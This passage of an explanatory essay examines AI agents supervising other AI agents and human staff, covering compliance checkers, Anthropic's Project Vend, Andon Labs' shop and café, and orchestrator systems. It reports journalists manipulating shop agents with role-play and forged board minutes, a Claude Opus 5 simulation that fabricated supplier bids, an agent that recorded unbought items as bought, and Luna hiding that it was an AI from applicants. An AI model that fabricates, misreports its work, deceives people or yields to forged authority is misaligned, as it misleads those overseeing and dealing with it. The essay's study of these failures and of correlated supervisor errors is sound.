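There are nine times as many false alarms as false passes, but the false alarms are easy to find. An engineer examining the 180 flagged designs will discover that half are fine, and the architects of the fine ones will probably complain first. The ten false passes are among 820 approved designs. An inspector would have to recheck an average of 82 approvals to find each one, and neither the architect nor the owner has a reason to ask for a recheck.

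The missing complaints also distort the feedback. An agency that records only overturned rejections would see 90 mistakes, all of them false alarms, and might make the checker more lenient. Robodebt's errors were easier to notice than false passes, where the first sign of trouble may be an accident. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands and many knew what they had earned, yet the government took more than four years to stop.

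### The case for automated checkers

Human inspectors miss a great deal because they have little time. Walkerton's inspectors, for example, did not read the logs that contained the invented chlorine readings. Software could read every log every day. Even if it had missed a third of the falsified logs at Walkerton, it would probably have exposed the practice within weeks.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this advantage. It describes a model that checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules each. The model found policy exceptions that manual reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It also raised false alarms and did not flag that one application lacked its covenants, the conditions a borrower agrees to. Loans are not a safety matter and 11 applications is a small sample, but the study supports using a model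 as an extra reviewer.

The evidence for greater consistency is weaker. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) found that commercial models could not reproduce their own assessments of public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, even at settings meant to remove randomness. The passages they quoted as evidence changed more often than the verdicts, and one model's verdicts changed between days but not within a day. Human experts are inconsistent too, but an auditor needs to see the evidence on which a device passed.

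Ordinary software can supply that consistency. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) describes earlier work in which a language model translated building codes into scripts, reducing the time and effort of review. A script gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can examine it before anyone uses it. This check is essential because a mistranslated rule would be wrong for every building, much as averaging was wrong for everyone with irregular earnings. Current models still often misinterpret codes. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code. Proprietary models answered 80% to 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but experts put accuracy on open questions at only about 50% to 70%.

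The best use of a language model is therefore to search for violations that people would otherwise never look for, while qualified people or well-tested software keep the power to approve. Agencies also need to measure false passes deliberately, because complaints will not reveal them. They can mix documents with known violations into the checker's normal work and count how many it approves. The loan study similarly used applications with known exceptions, so its reviewers could see what the model had missed.

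## Project Vend: an AI chief executive supervising an AI shopkeeper

In Project Vend, one language model managed another, whereas the models in the compliance tests checked documents and calculations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI safety, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They later gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive. The case is better evidence about whether a modern AI catches another AI's mistakes than about the losses to expect in an ordinary shop, because only snacks, novelties and a little money were at stake and many customers were trying to trick the agents.

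### A shopkeeper that could not say no

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month in 2025. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers on the chat app Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. Its instructions were to make a profit.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused to sell harmful goods, but it lost money. Its biggest loss came from tungsten cubes, which one employee requested as a joke and many others then wanted. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

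Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Anthropic also warned that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

### Seymour Cash takes charge

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, covers the next phase. Claudius moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and got a manager called Seymour Cash. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back on a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Seymour required its approval for all financial decisions and banned margins below 50%. It also wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of its quarterly revenue target, although the figures in the message give a gap of $12,350.80.

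| Measure | After Seymour's arrival |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | Seymour refused over 100 and approved about eight times as many |

Seymour therefore approved roughly 89% of the requests. That doesn't prove it was a bad supervisor, because a shopkeeper who knows the rules may ask mostly for reasonable exceptions. The refunds and credits are more worrying because, as Anthropic points out, both gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part.

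The shop could have ended up worse off. If it had been giving 100 discounts worth $3 each and ten refunds worth $15 each, cutting discounts by 80% would have saved $240, but tripling refunds would have cost another $300. These figures are invented, because Anthropic gives no dollar values. Some of the extra refunds may also reflect higher sales. But anyone who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement, and the second prediction is that aggregated feedback hides errors in this way. Seymour may not have caused the whole fall in discounts either, because customers had begun to tire of asking for them.

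### Conversations that left the business behind

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of supposed triumph, and Claudius replied with even more extravagant praise.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same tendency in a business where a chief executive agent oversaw two operations agents. The models' language became more grandiose as they talked to themselves and each other. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to process refunds, the chief executive declared a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, the alarm escalated so far that agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

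A supervisor is supposed to reduce its subordinate's errors. Here each agent's message became the other's input, and because both tended to be enthusiastic, they could amplify each other's enthusiasm instead. The hierarchy was stable. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no operations agent overrule or bypass the chief executive. This eases concerns about rebellion, but under the fourth prediction such obedience is also a weakness.

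People outside the conversation could break the pattern. Another Andon Labs agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When someone questioned whether these deals were viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. In the company's experience, reminding an agent of its profit goal worked well to counter customers' requests.

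### What made the shop profitable

In the second phase, the shop mostly stopped losing money week to week, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to fixed procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. New software also showed Claudius what it had paid for each item and let it collect payment before ordering. Better prompts reduced its unwise discounts.

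Anthropic thought Seymour "wasn't much help" and might have been a hindrance, so the shop may have made money in spite of its chief executive. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, as the changes overlapped and the newer models probably helped too. But a procedure might work better than a second opinion, because Seymour was open to the same persuasion as Claudius, while a supplier's price stays the same however persuasive the customer is, like the physics engine's results in the building-design study.

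A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise. Anthropic considered it a more successful addition than Seymour, partly because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

### The boardroom coup at The Wall Street Journal

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, describes the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima. The business started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

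The first version of Claudius had no supervisor and ran on an older model, Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a few people could message it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, persuaded Claudius in more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. A colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved buying a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which costs several times the order limit. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

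The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour, who stopped the free offer. For a while, Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Then Long produced a forged document about the company's legal status and fake board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, and after they discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's supposed decisions and everything was free again.

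An Anthropic employee had already exposed a similar weakness. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted. It then declared that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive, though the vote was only about the name. The people running the experiment had to restore Seymour to the role.

In both cases, the agents accepted a claim about who was in charge without checking it. Seymour learned of the forged minutes from the agent it was supposed to supervise, much as Walkerton's health officials relied on Stan Koebel for information about the water. A message to Andon Labs could have shown that the board was fictional.

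Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another explanation. Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, may have filled up, and a long history can crowd out the original instructions. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude. The trial can't show how much Seymour helped, because the model changed at the same time and the journalists had already had a week of practice.

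### Why a shared weakness matters

Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to both agents running on the same model. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, both agents were ready to go ahead, and Seymour called the idea brilliant. Another employee had to tell them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.

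Suppose a shopkeeper makes the wrong decision on 10% of requests and a supervisor reviews every decision. The supervisor might miss 10% of those errors if its mistakes are independent of the shopkeeper's, but 80% if it shares the shopkeeper's weakness.

| Per 1,000 requests | Independent supervisor | Supervisor with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 20 |
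| Errors that get through | 10 (1%) | 80 (8%) |

These rates are invented, and nobody has measured Seymour's, but they show why testing each agent separately is not enough. Both supervisors could be right on 90% of requests when they decide alone, and the difference between them would appear only in which requests they get wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

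*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

With both error rates at 10%, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. A correlation of zero gives 1%, and a correlation of about 0.78 gives 8%.

Persistent customers probably make the overlap worse. They try one argument after another until one persuades the shopkeeper, and an argument that has persuaded one copy of a model has a good chance of persuading another.

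Experiments on other tasks support the concern. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and then check answers. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

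### Can a better supervisor restore independence?

Seymour was an early attempt. A company could give a supervisor different instructions, a stronger model, or a model from another developer. Each of these changes helps with some problems, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that it is hard to make a supervisor fully independent.

Prompts can fix a fault that someone has already noticed, as when Anthropic used firmer prompts to curb Seymour's late-night rambling, but they may do less about mistakes nobody has thought of. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had models look for them. Claude found much the same errors in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation or the original request, as it did in the original session. This is reason to doubt that clearing a full context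 window would by itself have given Seymour a different view.

One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The percentages are uncertain because the study's only author could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output.

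Gorbett and colleagues tested how well 15 open models judged true and false statements. When they estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. In the shop example, with both error rates at 10%, that would reduce the errors getting through from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the supervisor's error rate would reduce them further, to 2.9%. The benefit in the experiment was small and inconsistent. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false statements, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family, but under a second way of reading the models' activity, pairs from the same family accepted fewer.

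Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learn from similar text. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors were strongly correlated, but not detectably more alike within a model family than across families.

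These results do not fully support a simple rule of choosing a supervisor from a different developer. Lu and colleagues found a clear advantage in checking answers from another model family, but mainly on problems with a definite solution. Decisions about discounts or forged documents have no such solution. As with compliance checkers, the safest approach is to test the supervisor on known errors, in this case the shopkeeper's own. That test measures the 10% or 80% directly, whichever company made the model.

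Stronger models make fewer mistakes to begin with. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run Anthropic's vending machine much better than the AI now does. He has a stake in the technology, and his company has moved on to shops with human staff, but one test supports him. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a newer agent, Vendo, rejected a fake letter that *Fortune* staff sent on hotel letterhead, claiming official approval for a request.

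Vendo also lost track of several orders while handling dozens of requests at once, and it recorded items as bought when they were not. Even a supervisor with independent judgement would have thought the orders were complete if it relied on those records.

The kinds of mistakes can also change as models improve. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers and finished a year of competitive trading with a record average balance of $11,182. Claudius's generosity appeared in the accounts as a loss, but a chief executive that watched only profits would have rewarded Opus 5 despite the fabricated bids.

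## Andon Market and Andon Café: language models managing human staff

Engineers have long studied how people and automated systems work together, nearly always with the person in charge. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called this arrangement supervisory control and described it in *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control* (1992). The person plans the work, gives a computer occasional instructions, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong and learns from the result. The computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors.

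The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out problems with this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks. They also ask people to watch for rare faults, although even a motivated person cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a screen on which little happens.

Since April 2026, Andon Labs, which ran Project Vend with Anthropic, has had language models manage human staff in two real businesses. Luna manages Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. The models plan, instruct and monitor, while people open the doors, serve customers and make coffee. The tasks that Bainbridge said automation leaves to people now fall to subordinates. Co-founder Lukas Petersson joked to Fortune (2026) that "there's no API for a coffee maker", meaning that a program has no way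 to operate one.

The usual roles are only partly reversed, because Andon Labs' own staff supervise both agents. The hierarchy has people at the top, a language model in the middle and people at the bottom.

### How Andon Labs set up the two businesses

| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Luna, based on Anthropic's Claude | Mona, based on Google's Gemini |
| Goal | Make a profit | Make a profit |
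| Tools | Email, phone line, corporate card, internet, security cameras | Slack, email, job sites, online permit applications |
| Duties | Stock, prices, opening hours, hiring, rotas | Orders, utility contracts, permits, hiring, rotas |
| Legal employer of the staff | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |

Luna received $100,000 and, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* identifies Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna after the shop opened. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona runs on Gemini.

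An agent that works for months produces far more text than a model can consider at once, so it has to save notes and search them later. A rule the agent wrote in March has no effect in July unless something prompts the agent to look it up.

Luna hired its staff after phone interviews and offered some applicants a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always mention that it was an AI unless the applicant asked. It explained that mentioning it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so they have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and the company says no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

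According to *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and consults a human "Board" when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainty. Sceptics on the forum Hacker News had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's, and an agent's description of its own work is a poor substitute. The listed reasons for consulting the Board also give Luna no reason to ask about a problem with an employee if it doesn't recognise the problem.

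### A manager that rarely said no

Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of Andon Labs' findings, reports that Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received. One shop worker asked for the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Luna found that no one else could cover the shift, and the worker decided it would be better not to go. Luna insisted on granting the leave anyway, and the shop closed for the day.

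The 26 approvals do not prove that the agents would approve any request. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, and a manager that refused one request in ten would still approve 26 in a row about 6% of the time. The graduation case is more revealing because the worker had already offered a way out.

The agents were generous with money too. Mona offered one barista candidate more pay than they had asked for, and agreed to raises for others who emailed before their first day. Luna's staff were late 27 times, and Luna never gave them a formal warning for it. One worker told Luna to expect a half-hour delay and then stopped replying, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. Luna told the worker not to worry and to stay safe.

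Luna's most serious approval was of a request from an employee who was saving for a car and wanted to work every day in May. Luna agreed after asking a few sympathetic questions, and Andon Labs' staff had to cancel the arrangement.

Huxiu describes this as a breach of a local ban on working more than seven days in a row. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article from the technology publication The Decoder, says only that the schedule may have broken California law, which can require extra pay on a seventh consecutive day. TechFeed's version is closer to the law. California entitles workers to one day's rest in seven, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Mendoza v. Nordstrom* (2017) that an employer may let workers give up that day if they know about the right and the employer does not encourage them to waive it. The arrangement might therefore have been legal if Luna had explained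 the right and paid any overtime due, but a manager that does not consider the rule would do these things only by chance.

Being kind to an employee can conflict with safety. In the haulage example, a scheduling AI that granted every driver's request for extra shifts would put tired drivers on the road, as would one that miscounted their rest. The drivers would be less likely to object to the extra shifts, because they had asked for them.

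### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Six days before hiring anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Under its lateness policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then stopped using the policy. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late while working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of these late arrivals.

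The missing records could have kept the policy from working even if Luna had remembered it. If the 23 shifts were spread evenly over the four and a half months between the shop's opening on 1 April and Andon Labs' announcement in mid-August, the worker would have been late about 3.8 times every 30 days, enough to trigger a warning in the first month. The six recorded arrivals average only 1.3 every 30 days, so a manager relying on the log might never have counted three within 30 days.

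Lateness was one of several problems. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway, for $23 according to Huxiu. Another time, the worker announced a trip to a store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

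Andon Labs eventually told Luna to conduct "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the handbook but proposed only a verbal warning. Andon Labs' staff then told it that the employee had already had several formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. It advised a short, respectful conversation in person. Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

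Luna recommended the firing, so the company overstated Luna's role when it called this the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. People raised the question, supplied a crucial fact, approved Luna's recommendation and told the employee. Luna assembled the case and made the judgement, which is still a substantial part of a manager's job.

### Who gave the warnings?

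The Next Web reported that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months before the dismissal. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also describes escalating warnings and training. These reports are hard to reconcile with the finding that Luna had never given a formal warning for lateness, or with Luna's proposal of a verbal warning as a first step.

Huxiu's account best reconciles the conflicting reports. According to Huxiu, Andon Labs' researchers held the earlier conversations and told Luna that they had spoken to the worker several times and given one formal warning. Probably, then, the researchers warned the worker, and Luna sent informal messages that some reporters counted as warnings. The extra training remains unexplained.

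If this is right, two controllers were managing the same employee and one had no information about what the other had done. STAMP includes such poor coordination among its general causes of accidents. Here it made Luna more lenient, because a first offence deserves a milder response than a fifth, but it could as easily have made Luna harsher. If a human manager had privately agreed that someone could start late while caring for a sick parent, an AI with no record of the agreement would register only repeated lateness. Oliver Kayas, who has researched workplace surveillance for two decades, gave Success a similar example, in which an algorithm proposes disciplining an employee for missing a target but has no information about the employee's bereavement.

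### Putting the same decisions to other models

Andon Labs saved the situations Luna had faced and gave them to other language models, usually running each situation 21 times. For the dismissal, it ran seven models three times each.

| Decision | Result of the replays |
|---|---|
| Let an employee work every day for a month | Models refused in about two-thirds of 21 runs |
| Dismiss the worker who was often late | Four of seven models recommended dismissal every time; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
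| Hire a replacement who had missed the first interview | Models recommended hiring in all 21 runs |
| Same applicant, after a reminder of the dismissed worker's conduct | Models wanted to check references first in 18 of 21 runs |
| Same applicant, after none of the referees could be reached | Models still recommended hiring in 17 of 21 runs |

The models that refused the month of work mostly objected that the employee would get too tired, not that the schedule might be illegal. That objection is sensible and addresses the purpose of the rule. But a manager that relies only on how tired an employee seems may allow ten consecutive days of work if the employee sounds energetic. Knowing the law would give the manager a fixed point at which to stop and check.

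Andon Labs concluded that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently, but the evidence for this trend is thin. A model that recommends dismissal in 80% of runs would recommend it in all of three runs about half the time. After a user on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire the worker, Andon Labs tested it and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. A model with that rate would never recommend dismissal in three runs about half the time. The replays also tested what models decide once someone has asked the question and assembled the facts, whereas Luna's main difficulty came before anyone had asked.

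The hiring replays are more worrying. The applicant's CV listed more than 15 jobs in one disorganized block of text, and in 15 of the 21 runs the models interpreted this as broad experience. Luna could not reach any of the listed referees, yet it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The applicant missed out on the job only because Andon Labs required at least one confirmed reference. Anthropic attributed the weak supervision in Project Vend to both agents using the same model. Here seven different models made the same recommendation, so a second opinion from another developer's model would probably have been the same.

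Hiring this applicant might not have been a mistake. Many retail workers change jobs often, and the trial shift may have gone well. The models' willingness to proceed without the references they had just requested is better evidence of poor judgement.

### Where each failure began

Each mistake can be traced to a flaw in the agent's goal, its process model, or its memory of its own constraints, or to a failure to act without prompting.

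| Failure | Main fault | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Luna granted leave that closed the shop | Goal | Its instruction was to make a profit, but it put the worker's plans first |
| Luna approved a month without rest days | Process model | It did not connect the request with labour law |
| Luna recorded six of 17 late arrivals | Process model | Its records made the problem look a third of its real size |
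| Luna did not apply its attendance policy | Memory | It had written the policy but no longer consulted it |
| Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening | Memory | It had to email every employee to ask someone to come in |
| Luna let months of lateness pass without a review | Missing initiative | It considered dismissal only when Andon Labs asked |
| Luna first proposed a verbal warning | Process model, goal | It did not know about the earlier conversations, and its own policy already required more |
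| Mona ordered tinned tomatoes that no dish used | Process model | It had a poor picture of what the café needed |

According to TechFeed's summary, Andon Labs thinks current agents follow direct instructions well but struggle to retain knowledge over long periods and to act unprompted. The order of events suggests that memory was only part of the problem. Luna's policy called for a written warning after three late arrivals, but even with the policy in front of it, Luna proposed something milder for a worker who had been late 17 times. Luna might therefore have excused the worker even if it had never lost the handbook.

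According to The Next Web, every important decision followed a human prompt. Even Luna's order to "STOP" was a reply to a worker who had just announced a trip. Chronic lateness comes with no such prompt, because it becomes apparent only when someone adds up weeks of records.

Ordinary software could compare the rota with the time the door opened, count late arrivals, and send Luna the relevant paragraph of the handbook on the third one. This would fix the memory and initiative faults at almost no cost, and Luna would still judge whether the worker had a good excuse. It would not help if Luna read the rule and chose a weaker penalty anyway. To address that, someone would have to make the written warning automatic or require Luna to justify each exception to a person.

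### Does leniency make an AI boss safe?

Luna and Mona mostly erred by being too lenient, though Amazon's software has some of the coldness and strictness that people often expect of an AI manager. Petersson said a human boss would have been much quicker to fire the employee who kept arriving late, and that the experiment did not show AI to be more ruthless. He gave no comparison group, but few shop managers would tolerate 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts.

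He also blamed leniency for some of the shop's losses. Its balance fell by $38,800, from $100,000 to $61,200, over about five months. Rent at $7,500 a month would account for $37,500 of that if Luna paid it from this account, so the expensive lease, rather than leniency about lateness, could explain most of the loss. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put the remaining 999 on sale.

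Some of the agents' conduct was not lenient. The coffee website Sprudge reports that Mona often messaged staff outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. Barmann's site said in April that Luna was paying female employees less, although a shop with two or three workers is too small to show whether sex was the reason. The agents may not have intended to be harsh in either case. Mona, for example, does not need sleep, so nothing in its own routine marks the end of the working day.

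Petersson expects the balance to change because developers increasingly train models to pursue goals and to be "more ruthless". He doubts that people would want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replays support this only weakly, since dismissing a worker with this record is hardly ruthless. The simulated business in which Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers is better evidence that a model can pursue profit too hard. The same instructions to run a shop and make a profit could produce an indulgent manager with one model and a severe one with its successor. If an employer had designed its safeguards to protect the business from Luna's generosity, its staff would then be exposed to the new model's severity.

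### What people do under an AI manager

Staff will complain if a manager wrongly refuses them leave, but they have little reason to object when it wrongly excuses their lateness. Staff complaints would therefore have given Andon Labs a misleading picture of Luna. The worker who asked for a month of shifts was the source of that error and did not act as a check on it.

In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), an employee said the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, because he thought the colleague was unreliable. He worried more that Luna wasn't running the shop profitably. Other workers, according to Ynetnews, called reporting to an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting". These reactions come from a handful of employees at an unusual shop, so they don't show which would be typical.

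How staff could respond to mistakes depended on their authority. In Stockholm, Mona sometimes missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas took sandwiches off the menu for the day. They also displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. In San Francisco, two visitors from a Boston hospital's psychiatry department, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop was not authorised to take cash or a card, and with that permission could have completed the sale in a minute. Instead, the pair exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

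Laboratory experiments have examined situations in which following a machine is more dangerous. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. When the alarm sounded, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it make mistakes on the way to the room. In smaller follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

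The robot was a simple machine, and participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. Still, the experiment shows that people do not reliably disregard a machine they saw fail minutes earlier. Under time pressure, people may take an instruction as evidence that someone has checked it.

People seem more willing to resist a machine's instructions when they dislike them. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), a person or a small robot told 27 participants to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious job. Of those instructed by the robot, 46% continued to the end, compared with 86% of those instructed by a person. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) found, across four experiments with 1,701 participants, that people were less likely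 to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they attributed less of a mind to the AI.

Together, these experiments suggest that people catch an AI manager's errors more often when the instruction is obviously wrong than when the error is hard to see. The error is not obvious when a robot points down the wrong corridor or a rota omits a rest day. This matters for safety because the most dangerous instructions in earlier cases, such as a delivery deadline two minutes shorter than the last one, looked ordinary to the people who received them. However, none of the experiments lasted more than a few hours, and no participant depended on the machine for wages.

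### Should Andon Labs run such trials?

Andon Labs argues that AI managers are coming and that it is better to find their faults early, in businesses where people can step in. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* summarises the aims as documenting failures, measuring how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold and building safeguards. Andon Labs chose to study dismissal because it is one of the most sensitive parts of the relationship between boss and employee. The company says the result changed its expectations, as it had not been sure that current models would recommend firing someone.

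Barmann calls the shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing the company, though he concedes that it may foreshadow what happens at ordinary businesses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers it unethical to run experiments that take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He cites the Stockholm police, who received an application for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street Mona had never seen, and suppliers, who got repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona tried to change an order.

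His objection also applies to the job applicants whom Luna interviewed without telling them it was an AI. They had more at stake than a supplier who gets an unwanted email, and Andon Labs could have protected them by requiring Luna to identify itself at the start of every call. American universities generally need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people, but a private company spending its own money usually does not.

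Much of what the trials showed about the models' judgement came from the replays, which involved no employees, customers or police officers. Andon Labs could have obtained those results from invented personnel files, but it would have had to think of the situations first. Probably no one would have written a test in which the manager loses its own handbook, records only a third of the late arrivals and does not know that its human supervisors have already warned the worker. The live shop was useful for finding such combinations, which Andon Labs can then study further without involving anyone who has not agreed to take part.

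## Orchestrators: AI agents that direct other agents and read their reports

Luna and Mona each managed a handful of people, but an orchestrator is an AI agent that manages other AI agents, called subagents, often with no person between it and the work. It divides a task among the subagents and judges what they return. It learns about the work mostly from their reports, which are summaries by design. Orchestrators therefore test the second prediction, that aggregated feedback hides errors, more directly than the delivery platforms or warehouses did.

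### From a question to a finished report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research feature that the company added to Claude in 2025. A user might ask for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The system handles such a request in six steps:

1. The lead agent, which is the orchestrator, makes a plan. It saves the plan separately because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words).
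2. It writes each subagent a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. The subagents, usually three to five, search at the same time, each with its own context window.
4. Each subagent sends back condensed findings.
5. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If not, it changes its plan or creates more subagents.
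6. Another agent matches the claims in the finished report to passages in the sources.

In this system, the lead agent's briefs to its subagents are the control actions, and the subagents' findings are the feedback. Anthropic's early lead agents wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some lead agents created 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic responded by adding rules about effort to the lead agent's instructions, such as using one subagent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

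The lead agent waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it acts, so it cannot redirect one that has misunderstood its brief. It can only reject the result or order more work.

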